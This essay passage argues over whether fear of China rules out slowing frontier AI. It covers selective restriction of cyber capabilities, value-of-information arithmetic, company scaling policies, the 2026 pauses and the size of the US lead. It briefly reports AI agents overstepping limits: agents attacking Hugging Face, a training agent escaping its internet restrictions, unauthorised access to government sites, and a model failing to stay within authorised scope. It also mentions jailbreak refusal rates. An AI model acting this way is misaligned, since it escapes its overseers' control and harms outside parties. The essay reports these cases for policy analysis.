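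The most defensible way to extend the argument is to point out that one model has many capabilities, and if even one of them is worth having first, that is a reason not to delay the whole model. This is a good objection to a general pause in training, but it doesn't apply to everything people call slowing down, because developers can treat capabilities differently once they have trained the model.

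OpenAI did this in September 2026. On 1 September it announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, would come out soon, but that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cybersecurity features (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a plan to give the testers access first and then widen it through Daybreak Blue, the company's programme for defenders. Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) reported the release on 4 September, a month after the company's safety protocols had triggered a pause.

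OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with prohibited cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 59%, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a separate model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes, and invited defenders to apply for access. One customer can now use GPT-6 to tidy a spreadsheet while another, whom OpenAI has vetted, uses a related model to look for flaws in a power company's software.

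These limits are imperfect. The figures are OpenAI's own, and a refusal rate of 91.5% means that about one prohibited request in twelve got through, which may be enough for someone who can try a hundred times. The safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to offer special access to chosen customers, since Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. These limits don't work for a model whose weights are on the internet, because users can remove the refusals.

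A more basic limitation is that restricting who could use Astra's hacking ability didn't slow its development, because OpenAI had already built it. Restricting access is acceptable where the danger comes mainly from users, as with hacking and biological weapons, but it protects much less against an agent that might escape from the laboratory.

Even inside the laboratory, though, OpenAI was selective. After the Hugging Face attack, it soon restored a more limited and secure way for models to run code, then examined its research workloads one at a time. So a developer can hold back the most dangerous kinds of work and continue the rest. OpenAI complains that meeting its new security standards has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The defender can fairly count that against selective slowing, but the original claim was that nobody could slow capabilities separately at all.

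The Trump administration has been selective too. Its two-week ban on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 concerned those models' cybersecurity safeguards and didn't restrict the rest of the industry. Dean Ball, quoted in ChinaTalk, says that America now has "a de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime for frontier models". If he is right, the administration has been deciding model by model when to slow down, even though it says it can't slow down for fear of China.

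The argument about software flaws therefore counts against a long pause in all frontier training, but not against making models refuse to help with pathogens, giving defenders early access, or letting outside evaluators into the lab. To oppose one of those measures, an advocate needs to show that it would delay a model that can find software flaws.

### The capability that promises all the others

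Automated AI research gives the argument a second way to spread. An official who cares only about software flaws might learn that AI systems will soon do most of the work of building better tools for finding them, and decide that America must not slow automated AI research. She then learns that the same research will also produce better drones, medicines and spying tools. If China gets it first, America seems likely to fall behind in all of them. Any rule that might delay an AI company by a week, even a rule about chatbots for children, then looks to her like a threat in all these areas.

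She has some reason to think so. Amodei writes that if AI keeps improving with computing power for only another year or two, it will likely produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He adds that AI's ability to build better AI could speed up economic growth still further. If the first country to reach that point could stay ahead permanently, even a short delay could have serious consequences.

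But a country of geniuses in a datacentre has no factories, so the official's Xs would not all arrive at the same time, as she assumed. A research commentary from the Harvard Kennedy School argues that superiority in language models doesn't automatically become superiority in the physical world. Using AI at scale takes local governments that follow central guidance, investors, manufacturers willing to use robots, and a home market big enough to pay for it all. Automated research might produce a better flaw-finder almost immediately, since both the research and the product are software, but if it designed a better drone, someone would still have to build ten thousand of them.

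She also left out the results of automated research that she doesn't want. If automated research is valuable because it will bring everything, anyone adding up its value has to include the disasters. Amodei wants independent testers to examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research, which he includes because it "could accelerate these other risks". A system that can invent a better defence can also invent an agent that is harder to control. Which comes first depends partly on what its developers ask it to work on, and that is a reason to exempt safety work from a slowdown, as Amodei's proposal does.

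Even if automated AI research is as important as the official thinks, a rule that requires chatbots to treat children differently may not affect it. She would have to show that the engineers who work on complying with the rule would otherwise have been building the next model, and that there are enough of them to make a difference to that research.

### The six perceptions in Qian's "but China" bundle

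The argument also spreads through the evidence that people offer for it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. On ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria said that "everyone in the US AI community is a little bit afraid". He said that America had seemed to be pulling further ahead and that K3 was "shattering that illusion". He may have generalised too quickly from one release, but K3 is at least evidence about Chinese models, and much of the evidence that people cite is not.

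Qian, who researches Chinese AI at GovAI, calls this other evidence the "but China" bundle, six perceptions that together make people feel China is catching up or winning. Three concern inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three concern outputs (commercialization, the use of open-weight models, and diffusion, which means the spread of AI through the economy). Qian's general answer is that many of these things aren't critical to progress at the frontier, and that people get them wrong anyway by mistaking plans for achievements, resources for usable capabilities, and a few examples for the whole picture.

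The claim about *talent* is that China has a huge number of scientists and engineers, and that its top researchers are coming home. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, both returned from America. Qian answers that two famous returnees aren't evidence of a brain drain. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have less compute for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

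Qian's figure of 87 covers people who had already moved to America, not graduates who never left China. 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of the top researchers who took their first degrees in China are staying there to work. Americans could also worry about how much DeepSeek has achieved with a small staff. Qian is more convincing when she says that none of this would change much during a slowdown.

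China generates about twice as much electricity as America, and AI uses a lot of it. Qian replies that industry takes almost two-thirds of China's supply, and that China has less electricity per person. The comparison per person isn't very useful here, because a data centre needs the same amount of power however many people share the grid. Her main reply is much better. Electricity can't train a model without chips, and China is short of advanced chips and memory. She accepts that cheap power helps China to run less efficient chips, but if America slowed down, China would still have the same shortage.

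The third claim is that China has more *data*, because the state watches everyone and can reach websites that outsiders can't. Qian points out that pretraining relies on internet text and that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so Chinese and American companies train on largely the same, mostly Western, pages. Platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with one another. Tencent, which owns WeChat, could presumably use the content there, but that would help Tencent more than the country.

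Raw data is also becoming less important. Developers now make more of their progress in post-training, when they teach a model particular skills after it has learned from the internet. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026, while pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%. Post-training needs specialised exercises and examples, so footage from street cameras isn't much use. China's industry for producing these exercises and examples is at a very early stage, and Chinese developers still buy some of them.

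These three answers are mostly about whether a resource would give China a lead during a slowdown. They are convincing for a delay of a few months but would be much weaker for a ten-year ban, since in that time China could train more researchers and might learn to make better chips.

Qian puts the other three perceptions in the form "the US is good at the frontier, while China is good at X". People who think this way fear that if America slowed down, it would lose its one advantage while China kept its own. Qian answers, as she does in general, that these fields are mixed up with frontier capability and that people exaggerate China's success in them. Other people's figures partly support her.

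They support her on *commercialization*. Chinese AI companies earn far less than American ones, and 80,000 Hours adds that ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month. ChatGPT has more than twice that many a week.

*Open-weight usage* is a real Chinese success. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls Chinese open models "unavoidable" in global competition, and The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* gives Stanford's numbers. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of model downloads from Hugging Face and American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of the new models there that were adapted from existing ones were based on Chinese models. But nobody can download ChatGPT or Claude, so these figures leave out America's most popular models. Speakers from China's AI industry, in eWeek's *China’s AI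 Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, said openness alone would not make the country a leader, because American companies have much more compute and money.

China's plan for AI *diffusion* is the clearest example of a plan that people could mistake for an achievement. The Chinese government wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70% by 2027, according to Sheehan in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the "AI+" initiative behind this target had so far served mostly as a signal to rally officials and resources. Ding (2024), in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, argued that China was bad at diffusion, partly because it had been slow to adopt earlier information technologies.

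Figures on actual AI use differ enough that a speaker can choose one that puts China ahead or behind. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a McKinsey survey from March 2025 in which 56% of respondents in Greater China and 57% in North America used AI, but regular use at work was more common in Greater China (25% against 15%). Microsoft's researchers estimated in November 2025 that 15.4% of working-age people in China and 26.3% in America used AI. Because China has far more people, that would still mean about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones.

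Some serious people think China's industrial strength could matter more than a lead in models. A paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) series of working-group research argues that open models reinforce China's industrial dominance. If that is right, an advocate could say that America needs its frontier lead all the more, to make up for its weaker industry, but they would have to explain how a better model would do that. If the problem is that American manufacturers are slow to use AI, they could start with the models they already have, even during a pause in training the next one.

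## What is left of risk management when every risk gets the same answer?

Risk management means naming a hazard, deciding in advance how much of it is too much, measuring it, and acting differently if the measurement is too high. OpenAI did this with Astra. The hazard was hacking, the limit was the Critical threshold, and the response was to keep the most advanced cyber features from ordinary customers.

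Testing is useful here only because the results can change what the company does. Suppose OpenAI had decided beforehand to give everyone all of Astra, whatever the tests found, because China would soon have something similar. However thorough the tests were, they would have made no difference to the release. Anyone who answers every proposed delay with "then China wins" puts developers in that position, even if they never object to testing.

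In May 2025 Sam Altman asked senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", a phrase that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes. Taken literally, this would allow any number of tests as long as none could lead to a delay. He probably meant needless delay, since his company stopped some of its training fifteen months later.

### What a test is worth

Suppose the van driver's partner offers to lean out of the window and listen to the brakes. If he has decided to keep driving whatever she hears, there is no point in her listening.

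She could contribute what decision theorists call the *value of information*, which is how much better a decision turns out, on average, because you learned something before making it. If nothing you could learn would change the decision, the value is zero.

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has finished a model and can either release it today or spend three months checking and repairing it. There is a 10% chance that the model has a serious flaw, and releasing it with the flaw would do $1,000 million of harm. The three months of work would repair any flaw but would cost $150 million in lost sales and ground lost to rivals.

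Without a test, releasing the model costs $100 million on average (a 10% chance of losing $1,000 million) and delaying it costs $150 million, so the developer should release it. Suppose a test always detects the flaw and never raises a false alarm. The developer would then delay only when the test finds the flaw, which happens one time in ten, and would otherwise release the model at no cost. The average cost falls to $15 million (10% of $150 million), so the test is worth $85 million.

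| Developer's policy | Average cost without the test | Average cost with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay if the test finds a flaw | $100 million | $15 million | $85 million |
| Never delay | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |
| Always delay | $150 million | $150 million | $0 |

An imperfect test can still be worth running. Suppose it catches only 80% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models. It will raise an alarm 17% of the time, and the resulting delays will cost $25.5 million on average. It will also miss a flaw 2% of the time, which adds an average of $20 million. The total is $45.5 million, so the test is still worth $54.5 million to a developer who would delay when it raises an alarm. Even the perfect test is worth nothing to a developer who never delays, and if it costs $5 million to run, that developer would save money by cancelling it.

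A developer who always delays gets nothing from the test either. So someone who wants to slow AI down whatever the evidence shows has given up on risk management as much as someone who always wants to speed up. To avoid this, supporters of a pause have to say what result would make them end it, and opponents have to say what result would make them start one. Amodei does this, though only in general terms. He opposes a pause partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and he adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop".

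The zeros in the table apply only to the choice between releasing and delaying. A developer who refuses to delay could still use a bad result to warn hospitals, train the model to refuse certain requests, or write a fix after the release. The "China wins" argument allows any safeguard that takes no time. But if a test shows that a model might escape during training, the obvious response is to stop training it, which is a delay the argument rules out.

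### When the same answer is right every time

A defender of the argument can accept all this arithmetic but change one number. Suppose the rival is so close that a three-month delay would cost $1,200 million, mostly because the developer might lose the lead. The flaw would do only $1,000 million of harm, so the developer should release the model even if it certainly has the flaw. The test is then worthless because no result would change the decision, and the developer makes no mistake by skipping it.

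So a constant answer isn't irrational in itself, but it takes a lot to justify. The advocate has to show that the delay would do more harm than the hazard even after the worst result the test could give. It isn't enough that most models are probably fine. In terms of the fourth premise, *pH* has to exceed *qD* even when the test has made disaster look likely.

How bad that worst result is depends on the quality of the test. If the perfect test finds a flaw, the developer expects $1,000 million of harm. If the mediocre test raises an alarm, the flaw has only a 47% chance of being real, so the expected harm is about $470 million, and a delay that costs more than that is not worthwhile. The less reliable a test is, the easier it is to justify ignoring its alarms. Today's safety tests may be too unreliable to justify delaying a release, but that is a reason to pay for better ones.

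The advocate also has to make the comparison for the shortest delay that would help. A week may be long enough to switch off a faulty training environment. The comparison must then favor going ahead without a delay for every hazard. If it fails for even one, "China wins" doesn't answer every risk, and someone has to look at the test results.

Hegseth said that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. This comes close to asserting that the argument against slowing down never fails, at least for the armed forces. Arbel and Tokson report that he was talking about his order to integrate AI into a variety of military systems, and that he also said "speed wins".

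Hegseth's statement is sensible if it means that an army shouldn't wait for perfect software, since no alignment is perfect. But "imperfect alignment" could describe a supply program that sometimes orders too many boots, which an army can tolerate, or a drone that sometimes mistakes its own side's trucks for the enemy's. Hegseth didn't say how much imperfection would be too much, so an officer with a bad test report can't tell from his statement whether to stop. A limit, such as a maximum rate of misidentified targets, would have fixed this.

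Arbel and Tokson complain that people who talk about a race treat the modest benefits of leading as "categorical imperatives", and so skip weighing costs and benefits as governments do for prescription drugs and cars. They also think a lead in AI is much like a lead in any other industry, which many people in Washington would dispute. But their complaint doesn't depend on that view, because even if the lead is worth ten times what they think, officials can still weigh that larger benefit against the costs.

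### Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri calls this answer to every risk the *Regulation Sacrifice*. It is the view that every extra month of speed does more for national security than oversight could do by removing any risk. He sums up its promise as "win first, tidy up later".

According to Abiri, a government that gives up regulation for this reason assumes that going faster produces a lasting lead, that rules would slow its developers enough to matter, and that the lead would make the country safer overall. He thinks all three assumptions are false. He disputes the first by citing figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He argues that it makes no sense to trade permanent safeguards for an advantage that disappears that fast.

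Abiri argues that when both countries deregulate, both become less secure. A pathogen designed with an American model could infect people in China, so each country's safeguards also protect people in the other. When each government drops its safeguards and cites the other as the reason, people in both countries lose both sets of protections. Abiri expects the damage to come first from cyberattacks and disinformation, then from biological weapons in the hands of fairly small groups, and eventually from AGI that its makers can't control.

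He finds some of the same behaviour in Beijing. When China issued its rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped the draft's requirement that every service get a licence in advance, along with an unrealistic clause about accuracy. The final rules still made companies register their algorithms, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values", which is much more than America required. Abiri admits that the evidence about China's motives is circumstantial, because its officials don't deliberate in public.

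He is less convincing when he argues that regulation speeds up innovation. He says that environmental standards did not kill the car industry but "created Tesla and BYD". Even if they helped, emissions rules do not make carmakers stop designing cars, whereas some of the AI measures now under discussion would stop training for six weeks.

The argument about shared danger has a bigger gap. Someone who wants to make a pathogen will use whichever model has weaker safeguards. If that is a Chinese model, American safeguards protect people much less than they would if both countries had them. Abiri shows why America and China would both be better off if both regulated, but a government that fears the other won't follow needs a reason to go first. Formal models of races deal with this problem directly.

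### How rivals enter the companies' own rules

AI companies face the same difficulty with each other, and they have written it into their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards to keep the risk acceptably low. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, but otherwise the commitment did not depend on what anyone else did.

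Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's main reason as a collective action problem: the danger depends on what all the leading developers do, so if Anthropic stopped to add safeguards and the others didn't, the least careful companies would set the pace. The company now keeps one list of what it plans to do regardless of its competitors, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it won't promise to follow alone.

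Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, says when the company will delay based on where its competitors stand. These commitments cover only "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it thinks it has lost its significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors near that level can make such a case themselves, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

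That leaves out the situation people usually describe when they talk about China, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. It doesn't promise to delay in doubtful cases either, since it needs clear evidence of its lead or strong evidence of its competitors' caution. A reckless company in California would have the same effect as one in China.

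thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He's right that the promise is weaker. But a promise to stop at a threshold has its own problem, because it gives the company a reason not to notice that it has reached one. GovAI reports this as a second justification for the rewrite: since crossing the higher thresholds would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed them.

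That incentive is strongest when the measurement leaves room for judgement, as it did by then. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research. In its online history of the policy, the company admitted that being confident about this was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

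The new version keeps the measurements but changes their consequences. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It may go ahead even when the industry as a whole is creating a high risk, on the grounds that its own models add little to the danger from everyone else's. If that reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive can't approve it without the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic must also explain in the report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to get governments to act. So a bad test result can still change what the public learns and who has to sign off, even when it doesn't delay the release.

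The reasoning, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, can mislead even when every company applies it honestly. Suppose two companies sell models that would help a poisoner equally well. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would hardly help, because the poisoner would switch to the other one. So both keep selling, although withdrawing both models would stop him. Abiri makes the same argument about America and China.

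OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains the Critical threshold, handles competitors differently. The April 2025 version let OpenAI lower its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to remain more careful than the other developer. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, so this clause may have changed.

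The two companies ask for different evidence. OpenAI's clause applied after a competitor had released a model, which anyone can check. Anthropic's commitments depend partly on a forecast of what competitors will soon develop. People who say "China wins" are usually making a forecast too, and if a forecast is enough to set a safeguard aside, someone will always be able to offer one. But a company that waits until its competitor has released a dangerous model may lose its lead.

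### The pauses of 2026

If competition made delay impossible, OpenAI and Anthropic could not have done what they did in the second half of 2026.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, attributes the slowdown to an attack by the company's agents on Hugging Face in July and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. Heath (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the training that prepares its newest models for release stopped for two weeks, and its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Constantin adds that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power.

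OpenAI stopped again in September. On the 20th, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got around the restrictions on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. Within days, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* also lists unauthorised access to government websites among the incidents behind the pause. In December it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

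OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model to the public in October, but Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company was shelving it. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. This is the clearest case of a test result changing a decision, because OpenAI had already scheduled the release.

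OpenAI has since made such decisions routine. A model now needs a safety review before it can move from research to use by employees, and another before it can go to customers. OpenAI says the new requirements slow its releases. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that the engineers could work on security.

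On 30 November, by contrast, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model and said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. It used the time to move people to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, much less than Amodei recommends for the industry.

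Anthropic's delay is weaker evidence of a working threshold than OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, because no test result triggered it. Its length does depend on evidence, since Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. But the company's own policy doesn't seem to have required a delay. Earlier in November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That sounds like the doubling that makes a model "highly capable", but Anthropic had specified in July that AI progress must actually speed up, not just be much faster than it would have been without AI's help.

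Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and he announced them eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI's leaders say that their September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Both companies slowed down even though they were competing closely with each other and with Chinese developers who were behind them.

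These delays count against the claim that every delay hands China the lead, but there are fair reasons not to use 2026 to predict what would happen in a long pause. The delays were short, and the companies chose them. An executive who stops for six weeks may know that no competitor can catch up in that time, and would worry more about a year. OpenAI had also just seen its agents attack another company's computers, so it may have been protecting itself from lawsuits as well as protecting the public.

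The lesson OpenAI's leaders draw from the September pause partly supports the other side. Altman and Greg Brockman say they had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). They want shared standards requiring every company to prove that its safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold, so that careful companies would not fall behind.

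That would require a measure all the companies trusted. Altman and Brockman suggest a combination of tests, including *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. Webtekno reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and that it misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI has published scores, but they come from its internal code, so a competitor deciding whether to stop at the same threshold would have to take OpenAI's word for them.

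## How far ahead is the United States, and how much slowing would that lead cover?

A six-week pause can shorten America's lead over China by six weeks at most. Whether that matters depends on how long the lead is, and recent estimates range from three to nine months. Others express the lead as a percentage or a ratio of computing power, which can make it look much smaller or much larger.

### Months, percentages and chips

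Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. China's lag is the time between an American model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. American companies have held the top score since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The comparison covers models up to December 2025.

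Any single comparison is much less reliable than the average. In July 2025 Alibaba released a model that scored 145.3, slightly below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had released o3 in April but announced it the previous December, so Alibaba was either three or seven months behind. (Epoch presumably didn't count from April, since its lowest figure is four months.) Epoch's uncertainty range for the Alibaba model's score, 141.9 to 148.4, is equivalent to about seven months of progress, since the top score rose by a little under one point a month between 2023 and 2025. The tests are therefore too imprecise to support a new estimate of the lead after one release.

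Later measurements are close to Epoch's average. In November 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch comparison that put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also cited Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking tasks and placed two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, according to NDTV. That lag was six to ten months for most of 2025, so China may have gained some ground in hacking, the capability that worries Washington most.

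The American lead looks smaller when expressed as a percentage. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on the Arena leaderboard, down from 17% in 2023. Arena users vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg's research arm found a gap of 6%, after a year in which it had averaged 10% to 15%. But in November the best Chinese model scored 47 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis and the best American one scored 65, a gap of 28%.

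These figures come from different tests and dates, and none measures the lead in months. Two models a year apart can get nearly the same score on a test that most models do well on, and the gap opens again when testers add harder questions. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, and Tom's Hardware says Chinese models lost some ground as a result. Abiri cited a gap that fell from 9% to 2% as evidence that leads disappear, but that is also a gap in performance, so it doesn't show how many months the lead shrank by.

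America's lead looks largest when measured in computing power, but this measure also depends on what people count. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that America and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. America has only about ten times as much available to use, because Chinese companies also buy American chips legally, smuggle them, and rent time on them in other countries. In an earlier IFP estimate comparing the top laboratories on each side, the ratio was 16 to 1.

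All the measurements in months rely on models that outsiders can test. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead. eWeek reports that Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, told an audience in China that the gap "may in fact be widening" because of what American companies haven't released. He can't have seen those models either, but as a competitor he has no obvious reason to overstate the American lead.

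### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, which frightened many Americans in July 2026, was about as far behind the best American models as Chinese models usually are. Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to those models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that a joint assessment by the American and British governments concluded that it was closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. The White House said that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, using data it had illicitly taken from American laboratories.

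David Sacks was among those who argued against slowing down after K3 came out, NDTV reports. Officials had been uneasy since June, when they told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Chinese models had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies expected. Trump said at the time that "we're beating China by a lot". Both views could be consistent with a six-month lead, which may seem large to a president thinking about who has the best model and small to an official thinking about what a Chinese hacker could do by the end of the year.

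Forecasters have also overestimated China. Heim predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* in 2025 that Chinese models would probably catch up with American ones that year. At the end of the year, the best American models in Epoch's table scored between 152 and 154, and the best Chinese models scored about 145.

A lead of six or seven months in public models, and perhaps eight or nine counting unreleased ones, fits most of this evidence.

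### Why China isn't further behind

The United States has sixteen times as much compute as China, so it ought to be further ahead than it is. ChinaTalk describes an IFP estimate, based on how AI models have improved with compute in the past, that this advantage should give it a lead of about 13 months. IFP attributes about 6.5 months of the shortfall to distillation.

Distillation works because finding a solution takes much more computing than copying one. American companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a hard problem repeatedly and learns from the attempts that succeed. A Chinese company can ask the finished model for its solutions and train its own model on them, without spending computing on the failed attempts. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on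 a maths test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

Companies often distill their own models to make smaller versions, as the security think tank CNAS (2026) explains. American developers object when a competitor does it against their terms of service. Toner (2026) told senators about Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. According to ChinaTalk, about 13 million of those came from MiniMax, which was mostly after *agentic coding*, the ability to write and test software without supervision. Alibaba later ran a campaign of 151 million exchanges, also aimed at software engineering. China seems to have copied most in coding, where it is also closest to America. Models also need this skill to attack computers or help build their successors.

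ChinaTalk thinks drafting, or following America's lead, saves China a little more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of it. China is now six or seven months behind, and ChinaTalk estimates that it would be 13 or 14 months behind without drafting. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

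The evidence for the 6.5-month estimate is thin, as ChinaTalk admits. IFP relied on material such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments, in which the company had full access to the teacher model. Moonshot, by contrast, can only send questions to Claude and has to avoid detection by Anthropic. If compute predicts a 13-month lead and the actual lead is about half that, anything that helps China could explain the difference, including good engineering.

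An American slowdown would slow China too if China keeps up by distilling American models, because there would be less to copy, but not if it keeps up because its engineers get more out of each chip. DeepSeek has invented ways of saving compute, but American companies can read about them and use them too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that when both sides benefit equally from a trick, "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap." Laboratories with more chips can also run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect those with fewer chips to find more tricks. Distillation is therefore the better explanation, though nobody has run a test that separates the two.

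### Amodei's rule

Under Amodei's rule for pacing, democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake them.

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two by slowing down, which is longer than America's lead of about seven months. He could make up the difference by persuading China to slow down too, or by lengthening the lead first. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes a possible lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be almost exactly enough. IFP thinks government action might, in the best case, extend the lead to more than two years.

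A country that uses up its lead by slowing down now also can't use that lead later. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an early statement of the case for racing, argues that every month of lead will matter for safety later, because the greatest danger comes if democracies and dictatorships enter an intelligence explosion with neither clearly ahead and neither daring to be careful. Someone who believes this could support an American slowdown later but oppose one now.

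It is hard to know when to use the lead to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. From the policies they favoured, she gathered that they wanted the lead to be as large as possible. If the United States is never willing to use its lead, having one won't help it slow down.

To the extent that Chinese companies keep up by building on American advances, an American slowdown would slow them too, so the United States could delay its own progress by more than its measured lead before losing that lead. How much more depends on the kind of slowdown.

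### The price of a release delay

ChinaTalk expects that holding finished models back longer would preserve America's true lead and might widen it. The following dates are an illustration based on its figures.

Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 January and releases it the same day. A Chinese company that can copy from the released model matches it 6.5 months later, in the middle of July. Without copying, it would need 13 months. If the American company instead tests the model for six months and releases it on 1 July, the Chinese company can't begin copying until then, so it catches up in the middle of the following January. The gap the public sees is still 6.5 months, but the Chinese company now matches the model 12.5 months after the Americans finished it.

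The trick stops working if the delay is long enough. If the American company waits a year to release its model, the Chinese company matches it independently in month 13. Customers would see an American lead of only a month, even though the American company would have spent that year building something better. With a delay of more than 13 months, the best model on sale might be Chinese.

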